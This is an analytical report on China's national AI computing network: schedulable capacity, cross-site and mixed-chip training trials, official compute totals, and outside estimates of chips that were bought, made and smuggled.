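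If a training run has to stay at one site, its size is limited by the largest block of free chips at any one site, not by the network's total. Shenzhen's platform, for example, brought together more than 17 EFLOPS of AI computing from over 130 pools around the country. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 17,000 H100s, which is more than CAICT's 10,000-chip rule of thumb. The average pool, however, would have the equivalent of only about 130 H100s. Some pools must be much bigger, but the platform's total doesn't show that a customer could do a large training run on it.

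The carriers' trial networks also seem to handle mostly small jobs. According to CAICT, they had served over 7 million users and supplied over 16 million card-hours by about the end of 2025. That averages a little over two card-hours per user. One training run on 10,000 chips would use the same total amount, 16 million card-hours, in 67 days.

Zhengzhou is different because it has 60,000 AI chips at one site. A customer who got 10,000 of them for two months could do a large training run without using any other site. This does not show that anyone has done so, and the site would be just as large if it were not connected to a national network.

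### How national is it?

Every province now sends data to the China Computing Platform, so the network can count machines nationwide, but it can't necessarily send work to them.

Much less computing is registered for sale through the nodes. In December 2025, the national node had 117 EFLOPS connected to it, about 7% of the 1,590 EFLOPS of intelligent computing that China had according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Even 7% may be too high, because CAICT doesn't say whether the 117 EFLOPS is all AI computing, and some of the registered codes belong to machines that weren't available. The share has probably changed since, because MIIT has approved regional nodes in 2026 and the national total has grown quickly.

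In China Mobile's Sichuan pilot, the regional platform could monitor more computing than it could schedule or sell. The company first gave codes to all its computing in the province, so that the platform could monitor more than 540 PFLOPS (0.54 EFLOPS). It then marked the part that others could schedule. Only its public cloud was connected closely enough for the platform to start and stop a customer's service. China Mobile listed just over 20 types of machine for sale, and a little more than ten customers could order them online. CAICT chose the pilot as a model for others.

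Some local governments have much bigger plans. Chongqing's government wants 100 EFLOPS of "schedulable" intelligent computing by 2027, nearly as much as the national node had connected from the whole country at the end of 2025.

The amount traded is less clear, because the published figures for the China Computing Platform's marketplace cover products and registered users but not sales. Guizhou reported that trade on its provincial platform passed 10 billion yuan in 2024. That seems too high for AI jobs alone, given that China Mobile earned 5.3 billion yuan from AI computing services nationwide in the first half of 2026. Guizhou's figure probably includes ordinary cloud services or large contracts that the buyer and seller would have signed without the platform.

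### Incompatible chips and reluctant owners

A platform can't send a job to just any free chip. Software for Nvidia's chips normally uses the company's CUDA tools, while Huawei's chips need a different set called CANN. CAICT says moving a model from one maker's chips to another's can mean rewriting a lot of code. In practice, this incompatibility splits the national pool into several smaller ones. Tom's Hardware suggests the government may have to let customers choose their hardware, which would fill the Nvidia machines but do little to increase the use of Huawei's.

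MIIT is trying to fix this. The action plan includes the goal of training one model on a cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips of different designs. In its 2025 technology challenge, MIIT also asked for a platform by 2026 that would work with several chip designs and keep 10,000 chips training stably for at least 30 days. This research goal suggests that Chinese companies were still finding it hard to do this reliably, even at one site.

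The network also has to bring together more than 7,000 owners, by CAICT's count, with different equipment and control software. Regulators have started pushing owners to join. Shanghai, for example, is using its safety supervision to get computing centres to join the system, and it asks scheduling companies to register their business.

Owners with idle machines have good reasons to join anyway. The supercomputing centre in Taiyuan, for example, uses the National Supercomputing Internet to sell capacity it doesn't need.

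Companies that are short of chips have much less reason to share. Tencent spent 79.2 billion yuan on capital investment in 2025, less than it had planned, because it couldn't buy enough GPUs. A computing centre run by Weiqiao Guoke, which trains industrial models and does materials research, told the Economic Daily that its machines were almost 100% in use. Neither has much spare computing to offer a national pool. The computing easiest to rent through the network is therefore likely to be capacity its owners couldn't fill themselves, often in smaller sites or on less popular chips, which is a poor match for a very large training run.

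## Can one training run be spread across distant sites?

Developers can spread one training run over several data centres, but in the largest published Chinese example the sites worked independently for about two hours at a time. Chinese trials that kept distant chips synchronised throughout have used about a thousand chips over a few hundred kilometres, or two dozen over 2,000 kilometres. If cross-site training worked well on the national computing network, a run could use more chips than any single site has free.

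### Why chips need to exchange results

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate a small change to every parameter, and apply the changes. Engineers call the list of proposed changes the gradient, and it has one number for each parameter.

The simplest way to train a model on more chips is data parallelism. Each group of chips keeps a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups then have to average their gradients before the next step to keep the copies identical.

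Large models don't fit on one chip, so engineers divide the model as well. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the group with the next layers. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the work of every layer and must combine their results many times in each training step.

Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through 2,000 kilometres of fibre. That delay would make tensor parallelism too slow, because in a model with 96 layers and four exchanges per layer, it would add almost four seconds to the processing of each small portion of a batch. Engineers therefore usually keep these exchanges inside one server. Data and pipeline parallelism exchange results less often and can tolerate the delay. *CrossPipe* (2025), an analysis of training between data centres, rates pipeline parallelism as the most feasible method.

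Bandwidth is the harder problem. A server with eight AI chips may have eight network cards of 200 gigabits per second each, or 1,600 in total. A long-distance link of 100 gigabits per second, a sixteenth of that capacity, may have to serve thousands of chips.

### The bandwidth calculation

The China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI), also called the Future Network Test Facility, is a state research network with over 55,000 kilometres of fibre in 40 cities. It opened in December 2025 with a test that moved 72 terabytes of telescope data about 1,000 kilometres, from Guizhou to Hubei, in 1.6 hours. That is an average of 100 gigabits per second, which matches the calculation in Tom's Hardware's *China's new nation-spanning network eclipses 100 Gbps transferring 72 terabytes across 1,000km*.

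The published details aren't entirely consistent. Science and Technology Daily, whose reporter watched the demonstration, described two channels of 50 gigabits per second each. One channel alone would have taken 3.2 hours, so the 1.6-hour figure may be for both channels together. The calculation below uses the more generous figure of 100 gigabits per second.

Gradients usually take two bytes per parameter. For a 100-billion-parameter model, one full exchange is therefore 200 gigabytes, or 1.6 trillion bits, and takes 16 seconds at CENI's speed.

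| Model size | Data per exchange | At 100 gigabits per second | At 800 gigabits per second | At 10,000 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters | 200 GB | 16 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| 1 trillion parameters | 2,000 GB | 160 seconds | 20 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

These times are for two sites that send data to each other at the same time. With nine sites, each site would have to send almost 1.8 times as much data in a standard exchange.

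How much a 16-second exchange slows training depends on how quickly the chips finish each step. Suppose 10,000 H100s train the 100-billion-parameter model on batches of 16 million tokens, at 40% of their peak speed. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so each step needs about 10^19 operations and takes 2.4 seconds. If the chips then wait 16 seconds for the exchange, they are idle 87% of the time. At 800 gigabits per second they are idle 45% of the time, and at 10,000 gigabits per second about 6%. Software can avoid some of the wait by sending data while the chips compute. If the two overlapped perfectly, about 670 gigabits per second would be enough to keep the chips busy.

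Exchanging results less often helps much more. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. With an exchange every 64 steps, the same 16-second wait would take up 9% of the training time. With an exchange every two hours, it would take up 0.2%, and even a trillion-parameter model would spend only about 2% of the time waiting. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from the same data.

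Pipeline parallelism avoids sending the gradient over the long link, but it doesn't necessarily reduce traffic. The first site has to send the second its intermediate results for each token, so traffic grows with the number of tokens. If the 100-billion-parameter model represents each token as 8,192 numbers between layers, one 16-million-token batch produces about 260 gigabytes of traffic in each direction. The link would have to carry nearly 900 gigabits per second to keep up with 10,000 H100s.

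### CENI's 98% claim

Liu Yunjie, who leads the CENI project, told Science and Technology Daily in December 2025 that training across 2,000 kilometres could reach 98% of a single data centre's efficiency with the same amount of computing. Liu also said that a model with around 100 billion parameters needs more than 500,000 rounds of training, and that one round on CENI takes about 16 seconds.

Each 16-second round is a whole training step, including the computation, so the match with the gradient calculation above is a coincidence. At that rate, 500,000 rounds would take 93 days. Liu said that each round took over 20 seconds longer with competing traffic on the line and CENI's traffic control turned off. That would add about four months to the run.

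News reports repeated these figures without the details needed to judge them. Xinhua's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025) gave the 16-second figure. Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025) gave the 98% figure and said that the country's top computing centres could in effect operate as a unified system. Neither article said how many chips the test used.

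The answer is probably 24 chips. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (周, 孙 and colleagues, 2025), published four months before Liu's interview, describes an experiment by Purple Mountain Laboratories and a Jiangsu institute that works on future networks. They trained a 101-billion-parameter model on 24 Nvidia H20s over more than 2,000 kilometres of fibre, and measured 97.95% of single-site efficiency in their best test. Nvidia slowed the H20 down for export to China, and 24 of them have about the same peak speed as four H100s.

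The experiment used pipeline parallelism, and the white paper gives full results:

| Test | Time per round | Speed compared with one site |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 60.7 seconds | 100% |
| Two sites | 68.4 seconds | 89% |
| Two sites, sending data during computation | 64.4 seconds | 94% |
| Two sites, with competing traffic and no traffic control | 171.1 seconds | 35% |
| Two sites, with competing traffic and traffic control | 70.2 seconds | 86% |
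| Two sites, link limited to 0.4 gigabits per second | 185.3 seconds | 33% |
| One site, larger batch | 210.4 seconds | 100% |
| Two sites, larger batch | 214.8 seconds | 98% |

The 98% result depends on the larger batch. Some chips sit idle while the pipeline fills at the start of each batch and empties at the end, and a larger batch spreads that idle time over more work. But developers can't keep enlarging batches to offset the slowdown from distance, because beyond some point the model learns less from each additional token.

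No round in the white paper took 16 seconds, so Liu may have been describing a later, larger test. If that test used the same model and the smaller batch, it would still need only a small cluster of about 90 H20s to reach that speed.

The experiment is good evidence that a training run can tolerate the delay over 2,000 kilometres. It is also fair evidence that CENI's traffic control helps, since competing traffic more than doubled the time per round without it. But the experiment hardly tested bandwidth. The 24 chips processed about 8,100 tokens per second, so the link needed to carry only about half a gigabit per second in each direction. The run on 10,000 H100s described above would need well over a thousand times as much bandwidth.

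周 and colleagues advocate pooling, but they don't expect the largest training runs to use it. They want the pooled network to serve companies that adapt an existing model to their own data, which they estimate takes a few dozen chips about three days. They expect developers of large general-purpose models to choose identical chips in one building if possible, or otherwise in the same city, and to use no more than three sites.

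### Larger trials

China Telecom has run the largest Chinese trials with closely synchronised sites. It trained a 175-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3 on 1,024 GPUs connected by 120 kilometres of fibre, at over 95% of single-site efficiency, according to MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training*. Each wavelength of light in the fibre carried 800 gigabits per second, eight times CENI's test speed, and one fibre can carry many wavelengths.

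Lei, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), from China Telecom and Huawei, describe what looks like the same set-up in *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*. They report a loss of only 3% between two data centres 120 kilometres apart. Their system controls how much each server sends and prioritises critical packets, since a few late packets can hold up every chip. China Telecom later extended the distance to 500 kilometres, with 1,024 GPUs and a 177-billion-parameter model. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* calls this a pilot commercial deployment.

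The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, announced a training run over 1,500 kilometres with China Telecom and China Unicom, using different kinds of chips. 周 and colleagues cite it as a sign of progress but complain that the industry discloses few details about such work. *GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025), from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, adapted pipeline parallelism to Huawei's Ascend chips and cut the share of time that chips sat idle by up to 79%. That reduction is relative to a less efficient method, so it can't be compared with the 3% loss in the China Telecom trial.

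Some other impressive figures come from data transfers that involved no model training. China Mobile reported a transfer at 70 gigabits per second over 5,000 kilometres, according to China Electronics News in April 2025. A year earlier, 梁腾 and colleagues tested a 2,100-kilometre connection between Shenzhen and Zhongwei. They gave three reasons for wanting such links: AI needs more computing, export controls limit how many advanced chips one centre can get, and local governments have scattered China's clusters around the country.

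Outside China, Nvidia reported in 2025 that it had run training of a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at 96% of single-site speed. Google's 2025 technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models describes synchronised training at a larger scale, on several groups of 8,960 chips each across more than one data centre, but doesn't give the distance or the loss of speed. A company that controls the chips, the software and the fibre can therefore closely synchronise large sites, but a customer who rents spare machines from several owners on the Chinese network controls none of these.

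Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is easier to divide between sites. The model generates many answers, a scoring system grades them, and the developer uses the grades to update the model. Most of the computing goes into generating answers, and the machines doing this need only an occasional fresh copy of the model. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test in which one data centre updated the model and another generated the answers. Each GPU generating answers waited 7.8 seconds for a new copy under the usual method. With the improved method, only the first two GPUs waited for the long-distance transfer, for 2.5 seconds, and the others copied the model locally.

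### One model on nine clusters

The strongest Chinese evidence comes from a run without close synchronisation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Di-PS*, trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 2.3 trillion tokens over 33 days, using up to nine clusters and 10,112 chips. The National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military, led the work, with the Shanghai AI Laboratory as a partner. The researchers presented it openly at an American networking conference in May 2026.

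The run was a production job, and it used ordinary internet protocols over connections of 10 to 25 gigabits per second. It worked as follows:

1. Each cluster held a complete copy of the model and trained it independently on its own share of the data.
2. About every two hours, a cluster sent its updated parameters to a group of 16 ordinary servers without AI chips.
3. Those servers compared the size of the cluster's changes with earlier ones and rejected any that looked abnormal.
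4. They averaged the remaining changes, giving more weight to clusters that had processed more text.
5. The clusters downloaded the new model and continued.

For the slowest clusters, a round of sending, averaging and downloading took about 440 seconds, or 6% of two hours, which is the overhead that Li and colleagues report. Each cluster needed less than one gigabit per second, averaged over the whole run.

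The arrangement also coped well with breakdowns. One newly built cluster failed 31 times in the 33 days, but the others kept training. In a closely synchronised run, each of those failures could have stopped every chip.

The 6% covers only time, not any loss in how well the model learned. Nobody trained the same 100-billion-parameter model at a single site for comparison. In a test with a 14-billion-parameter model, the cross-cluster version did better than the fully synchronised one on one benchmark and slightly worse on two. The large model scored 81.4 on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, against 79.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 85.0 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Any loss in learning was therefore probably modest, at least at this size.

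Li and colleagues call such clusters geographically distributed but don't say how far apart these nine were. Distance matters less here than in CENI's test, because a delay of 10 or 20 milliseconds makes little difference to a transfer that takes minutes, provided the software keeps enough data in transit. Either these clusters were close together, or CAICT missed the most important example when it described cross-site training as still in short-distance trials.

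### Mixed chips

A training run that used China's spare computing would probably have to mix chips from different makers. Their incompatible software makes it hard to move a job from one kind of chip to another, and it also hinders the exchange of data between chips during a run. In a closely synchronised run, fast chips also have to wait for slow ones. *H2*, a paper on training with more than 1,000 chips from several makers, lists these differences among the main causes of inefficiency.

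Huanqiu reported that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's DeepLink platform is meant to let different chips train together through a common communication protocol. But Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, found little public evidence of anyone training one model on several makers' chips.

Zhou and colleagues combined different chips on a small scale, adding four BI150 cards, made by the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX, to their 24 H20s. Their software gives each chip a share of the model's layers that suits its speed. The time per round fell from 64.4 to 54.5 seconds, and they report an efficiency of 95% per card. Each BI150 card contains two processors, and counting those separately lowers the figure to about 84%. Neither percentage is very informative, because an Iluvatar processor and an H20 run at different speeds.

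Loose synchronisation makes it much easier to mix chip types. In the nine-cluster run, the fastest chips had more than twice the peak speed of the slowest, but each cluster used only one type and ran at its own pace. The clusters exchanged only parameters, in a format they could all read. Combining results from clusters of different speeds needed special care, because a simpler method failed to train the model at all in a small test. Li and colleagues also warn that if some clusters are extremely slow, their updates arrive too late to be useful and their computing is wasted.

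### Compared with the largest single-site runs

Chinese companies have done larger runs without spreading them across distant sites. By 2024, Chinese engineers had built a single cluster of 18,432 Chinese-made chips. *云化的智算中心万卡集群创新与实践* describes it as able to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The largest known run on Chinese chips produced LongCat-2.0, a model that the food-delivery company Meituan released in 2026.

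Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* describes a model that has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses about 48 billion of them for each token, and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens of text. The company says training took "millions of accelerator-days". TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* reports that the training used a cluster of more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* notes that other reports were vaguer about the number of chips or gave a range of 50,000 to 60,000.

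Cunningham checked whether these figures were plausible. The model needed about 10^25 operations, which 50,000 chips of the likely type could perform in around 33 days. Meituan hasn't named the chip, but Cunningham infers a Huawei Ascend 910B or something similar because Meituan described chips with less than 80 gigabytes of memory. XYZ Labs reports that others infer the newer 910C, which consists of two processors with 64 gigabytes each. If Meituan counted each processor as a chip, the cluster would contain about half as many complete 910Cs.

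Meituan doesn't say whether all the chips were at one site, but they probably were, or at least in neighbouring buildings. It connected them in groups of up to 48 machines, with specialised links between the groups, and split the work in ways that require constant communication.

The nine-cluster run took about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, roughly a seventh of LongCat-2.0's total. Here are the main results side by side:

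| Run | Chips | Distance | Model size | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 周 and colleagues | 24 Nvidia H20s | Over 2,000 km | 101 billion | 2 to 11% without competing traffic |
| China Telecom, first trial | 1,024 GPUs | 120 km | 175 billion | 3 to 5% |
| China Telecom, second trial | 1,024 GPUs | 500 km | 177 billion | – |
| Nvidia | 3,072 GPUs | About 1,000 km | 340 billion | 4% |
| Li and colleagues | Up to 10,112, several types | Not stated | 100 billion | 6% |
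| Meituan | Over 50,000 Chinese chips | Probably one site | 1.6 trillion | Does not apply |

Simple arithmetic doesn't rule out spreading a run like Meituan's over several sites. One copy of LongCat-2.0's parameters is 3.2 terabytes, which would take a little over four minutes to send at 100 gigabits per second. Sending and downloading it every two hours would take about 7% of the time. By Li and colleagues' memory figures, each site would need at least 400 chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each to hold the model and its training records, and more to do useful work. The team's own 10,112 chips would take about eight months to complete such a run.

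Nobody in China has published a run like that. Chinese researchers have shown loosely synchronised training on about 10,000 chips, and close synchronisation on about 1,000 chips over distances of up to 500 kilometres. The Shanghai laboratory's 1,500-kilometre run has only been announced, with few details, and the 98% efficiency figure for training large models on a nationwide pool is extrapolated from 24 chips. Sugon exhibited a 100,000-chip Chinese cluster in July 2026, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026), but a display of hardware doesn't show that anyone has trained a model on all of it. If such clusters work, companies that can get one will have less reason to spread their runs across sites.

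## How much AI computing does China have?

China reported 2,592 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of September 2026, equal to about 2.6 million H100s. Analysts outside China got a similar result for early 2026 by counting chips. Both methods have large errors, but their agreement makes it unlikely that China has several times more AI computing than it reports. A few hundred thousand H100-equivalents could still be missing from the reported total.

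### The official figures

MIIT publishes a new total about every three months. Xie Cun, who heads its telecom bureau, announced the latest, 2,592 EFLOPS, at a press conference in October (周 and 赵, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*). MIIT was still using that figure in late November (Yicai, 2026, *工信部：截至9月底，我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS，同比增长146%*).

| End of | Official total (EFLOPS) | Added in the quarter | H100-equivalents |
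|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | – | 0.76 million |
| June 2025 | 788 | 40 | 0.80 million |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 (calculated) | 266 | 1.07 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 536 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 407 | 2.62 million |

The March 2025 figure comes from Digital China Summit (2025), the June 2025 figure from Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025), and the March 2026 figure from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). MIIT doesn't seem to have published a total for September 2025, but it said capacity grew 146% in the year to September 2026, which implies a September 2025 total of about 1,054 EFLOPS (2,592 ÷ 2.46).

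These totals are for 16-bit arithmetic. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) gives that format for June 2026, and Xinhua gives it for the National Data Administration's end-of-2025 figure. MIIT's latest announcement did not state the format, but nothing suggests that it changed.

The table uses the H100's more exact peak speed in this format, 0.989 petaflops (0.989 × 10^15 operations per second). Dividing China's 2,592 EFLOPS (2,592,000 petaflops) by this speed gives 2.62 million H100-equivalents. The actual number of chips is much higher because most of them are slower than an H100.

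The conversion assumes that data centres report the right speed for each chip. Nvidia also advertises a 16-bit speed for the H100 that is twice as high, but it applies only when the chip can skip certain zeros in its calculations, which most training doesn't do. Newer chips have even more advertised speeds. In July 2026, Huawei exhibited a system of 1,024 chips that it rates at 1 EFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic and 2 EFLOPS in 4-bit, according to *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026). Its 16-bit speed is probably about half an EFLOPS. A data centre that used the wrong advertised speed could therefore report two or four times its true capacity.

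The official total also measures the machines' maximum capacity, not how much of it is in use. It may leave out smaller sites, since Shanghai's registration notice covered only centres with more than 100 standard racks.

Officials don't have live data on everything they count. The National Data Administration said that China had 2,450 EFLOPS at the end of July 2026, of which its national platform monitored 1,450, or 59% (高 and 向, 2026, *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*). The rest must come from other reports or estimates. Wang and Wu's 72% for June was probably a share of the March total, since 72% of 1,882 is 1,355 EFLOPS. Taken with MIIT's figures for June and September, the July total would mean that China added 265 EFLOPS in July and only 142 in the next two months, so the two agencies may count slightly differently.

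### The jump in late 2025

Official capacity rose by 536 EFLOPS in the last quarter of 2025, after rising by 40 in the second quarter. MIIT has given no reason for the larger increase, which could be due to new construction, a wider count or a changed definition.

Some of the growth was real. Guizhou's computing capacity nearly tripled in 2025 to over 150 EFLOPS, more than 90% of it for AI, according to China Daily (2026). Beijing added 38 EFLOPS of intelligent computing and ended the year with 60 EFLOPS, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). Nationally, the number of standard racks in use rose from 10.85 million to 13.73 million in the second half of 2025. At 2.5 kilowatts each, the additional racks could supply about 7 GW. The AI chips added to the official total in those six months would need 1 to 4 GW, depending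 on their efficiency, so the new racks had enough power capacity for them.

But the supply of chips makes it hard to explain the whole jump this way. An increase of 536 EFLOPS is about 540,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in all of 2025. Even if all of them had been 910Cs, Huawei's best chip that year, they would have equalled only about 615,000 H100s. China would have had to install nearly a year of Huawei's output in three months, or large numbers of chips from other suppliers.

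Part of the increase probably comes from counting machines that were already running. Most provinces had yet to join MIIT's monitoring platform in August 2025, and automatic reports were replacing manual ones. Either change could have added existing machines to the total. Data from the second quarter of 2025 also supports this explanation, because the official total barely grew even though Chinese companies were buying a lot of AI chips around that time.

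A changed definition seems less likely. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) gives the June 2025 figure in 16-bit arithmetic, the format MIIT used a year later. MIIT also still uses 788 EFLOPS as its base for June 2025, since 2,185 EFLOPS is 177% more than that. If MIIT did widen the definition, it hasn't revised the earlier figures to match, so its annual growth rates exaggerate how fast China is building.

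The market research company IDC didn't expect the jump either. Tao reports that it predicted 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 and 2,782 for 2028. The 2025 forecast is close to the calculated figure for September 2025. China will probably pass the 2028 forecast by the end of 2026 if it keeps adding 300 to 400 EFLOPS a quarter.

### Counting the chips

The official total depends on what data centres report to the government. Analysts outside China can instead add up the chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled, made or rented. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, used this method to estimate a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

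| Source of chips | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The first three rows cover chips inside China and add up to about 1.8 million. The official total was 1.6 million at the end of 2025 and 1.9 million in March 2026. The December figure is probably the fairer comparison, because ChinaTalk's data mostly end in 2025, and in the middle of that year for some small chipmakers. ChinaTalk's count is 13% higher than the December figure, a small difference given the ranges in the table.

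The agreement between the two totals is useful because ChinaTalk doesn't seem to have used the official figure. A reader pointed it out in the comments, linking to a speech on the National Data Administration's website. But the totals don't measure quite the same thing, because ChinaTalk's includes chips that have broken down or are still in warehouses, while the official count may leave out small sites and include exaggerated reports. Some of these errors could cancel out.

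Legal imports are the best-known part of China's AI computing because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. Nearly half of this legally imported computing comes from Nvidia's H20. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, each with only 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. The H20 compares better with the H100 at running finished models, which depends heavily on memory speed.

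Huawei accounts for over three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing. ChinaTalk took its Huawei sales figures from Epoch AI, and warns that Chinese chips may not reach their advertised speeds. The smuggling estimate is much weaker. It comes from a simulation that draws thousands of possible values for each unknown, and the median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single criminal case.

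Rented computing is the largest and least certain item. It includes data centres in South-east Asia that Chinese companies use remotely from China, above all a large ByteDance project with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. The distance doesn't seem to prevent Chinese companies from using these machines for large training runs, because a faraway customer doesn't slow a training run at one site much. ChinaTalk writes that the distance probably does prevent this, though a reader disagreed in the comments. These machines affect what Chinese companies can train, but they aren't in China and presumably aren't in the official total.

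### An estimate from demand

A day later, ChinaTalk published a second estimate by a different author, who worked out how much computing China's AI services need. It also came to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and the two authors hadn't shared their results beforehand. The calculation went like this:

1. All use of finished models in China needs about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously.
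2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so China needs 431,000 of them.
3. Training needs another 128,000, which makes a minimum of about 558,000.
4. Only about 20% of all the chips that China has bought are in use at any moment, so the total is 2.8 million.

The last step multiplies the result by five because it assumes a 20% share, a figure that comes from conversations and common estimates. A 10% share would give a total of 5.6 million, and a 30% share would give 1.9 million. The match with the first article is therefore much less impressive than it looks.

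The first step is also doubtful. For business customers, the author assumes that one H100-equivalent processes about 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, the 140 trillion tokens a day that China used in March 2026 would need over 7 million H100-equivalents, thirty times the author's figure for all use. Most of those tokens probably took much less computing, for instance because small models handled them or because the models were reading text rather than writing it. But an estimate that can change by a factor of thirty with the computing needed per token is weak evidence of how many chips China has. The 558,000 minimum depends on the same assumptions, so it isn't firm either.

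### Huawei's output in 2026

ChinaTalk's count is out of date because China has added a lot of capacity since. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship that year.

Huawei's main limit is high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. Chinese factories make little of it so far. Epoch AI estimates that 430,000 of this year's chips will use leftover foreign memory or memory that Huawei smuggled in 2025. Another 750,000 will be 950PRs, which probably use slower, more common memory. Only about 240,000 will have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and 80,000 more will use newly smuggled memory.

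The official total rose by about 1,000 EFLOPS in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly a million H100-equivalents. Huawei would account for only about 660,000 of these, based on three-quarters of its expected output for the year. The official growth is still possible, because the other 350,000 could have come from other Chinese chipmakers, legal imports, smuggling, chips that companies bought in 2025 and installed later, or older machines that the count had missed before.

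### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s was smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is about a third of Epoch AI's estimate of all AI computing in China.

Epoch AI combined two methods. The first starts with criminal charges and press investigations into chips that left legal supply chains. These allegations cover about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up nearly 90% of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported tens of thousands more Nvidia chips than Nvidia could later find at its sites. Starting from these allegations, the first method gave an estimate of 530,000. The second method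 multiplies the number of dealers inside China by how many chips each one probably sells, and it gave about 700,000.

The biggest unknown is how much chip smuggling has gone undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10 and 80% of all chip smuggling, and most likely about 25%. If the alleged cases are all true, smugglers have moved about 350,000 H100-equivalents in total if 80% has been found, or 2.8 million if only 10% has. Epoch AI partly based its assumption on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be quite different from those for chip smuggling.

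Epoch AI's median is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's, mainly because Epoch assumes that more of the smuggled chips were Blackwells, Nvidia's generation after the H100. Evidence that Blackwells have reached China keeps growing. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two companies had installed them in a Shanghai data centre with links to Megaspeed (*Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, The Business Times, 2026). One company had offered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as collateral for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) loan, and its bank's filing gave the serial number. The other described a Blackwell server when it borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency.

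One such rack has about as much computing power as 180 H100s, so finding it hardly changes the total. But the size of the loan suggests there was more equipment. At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 a chip, the rack's 72 chips would cost about $3 million, far less than the company borrowed. Either the collateral included other hardware or the chips were much more expensive in China.

The official total probably includes many smuggled chips. Selling them isn't illegal in China, as Epoch AI notes, and both companies in the Shanghai case described theirs in Chinese financial documents. *China AI Firm Discloses $92 Million of Banned Nvidia Chip Servers* (Lin and Hawkins, 2026) reported a similar disclosure to Beijing in April. An owner might still hide such chips for fear of American sanctions or of losing its supplier, but a national total doesn't identify owners, so a company could report its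 chips to MIIT without much risk.

### The "dark compute" claim

In April 2026 some writers claimed that China had a huge hidden reserve of AI computing. The best-known version is The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post article. The article compared MIIT's 1,882 EFLOPS with China's capacity on the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The ratio of 6,000 implies that China's listed machines had a combined speed of about 0.3 EFLOPS.

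The comparison mixes different number formats. The TOP500 measures the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists need for precise simulations, while MIIT's total is in the much faster 16-bit format. The article notes this and estimates that 1,882 EFLOPS would be 120 to 230 EFLOPS in the TOP500's format. That alone reduces the ratio from 6,000 to between about 400 and 700. The true ratio may be lower still, because China has about 1.5 million H20s, which are well over 100 times slower in 64-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit. An H100 is only about 15 times slower.

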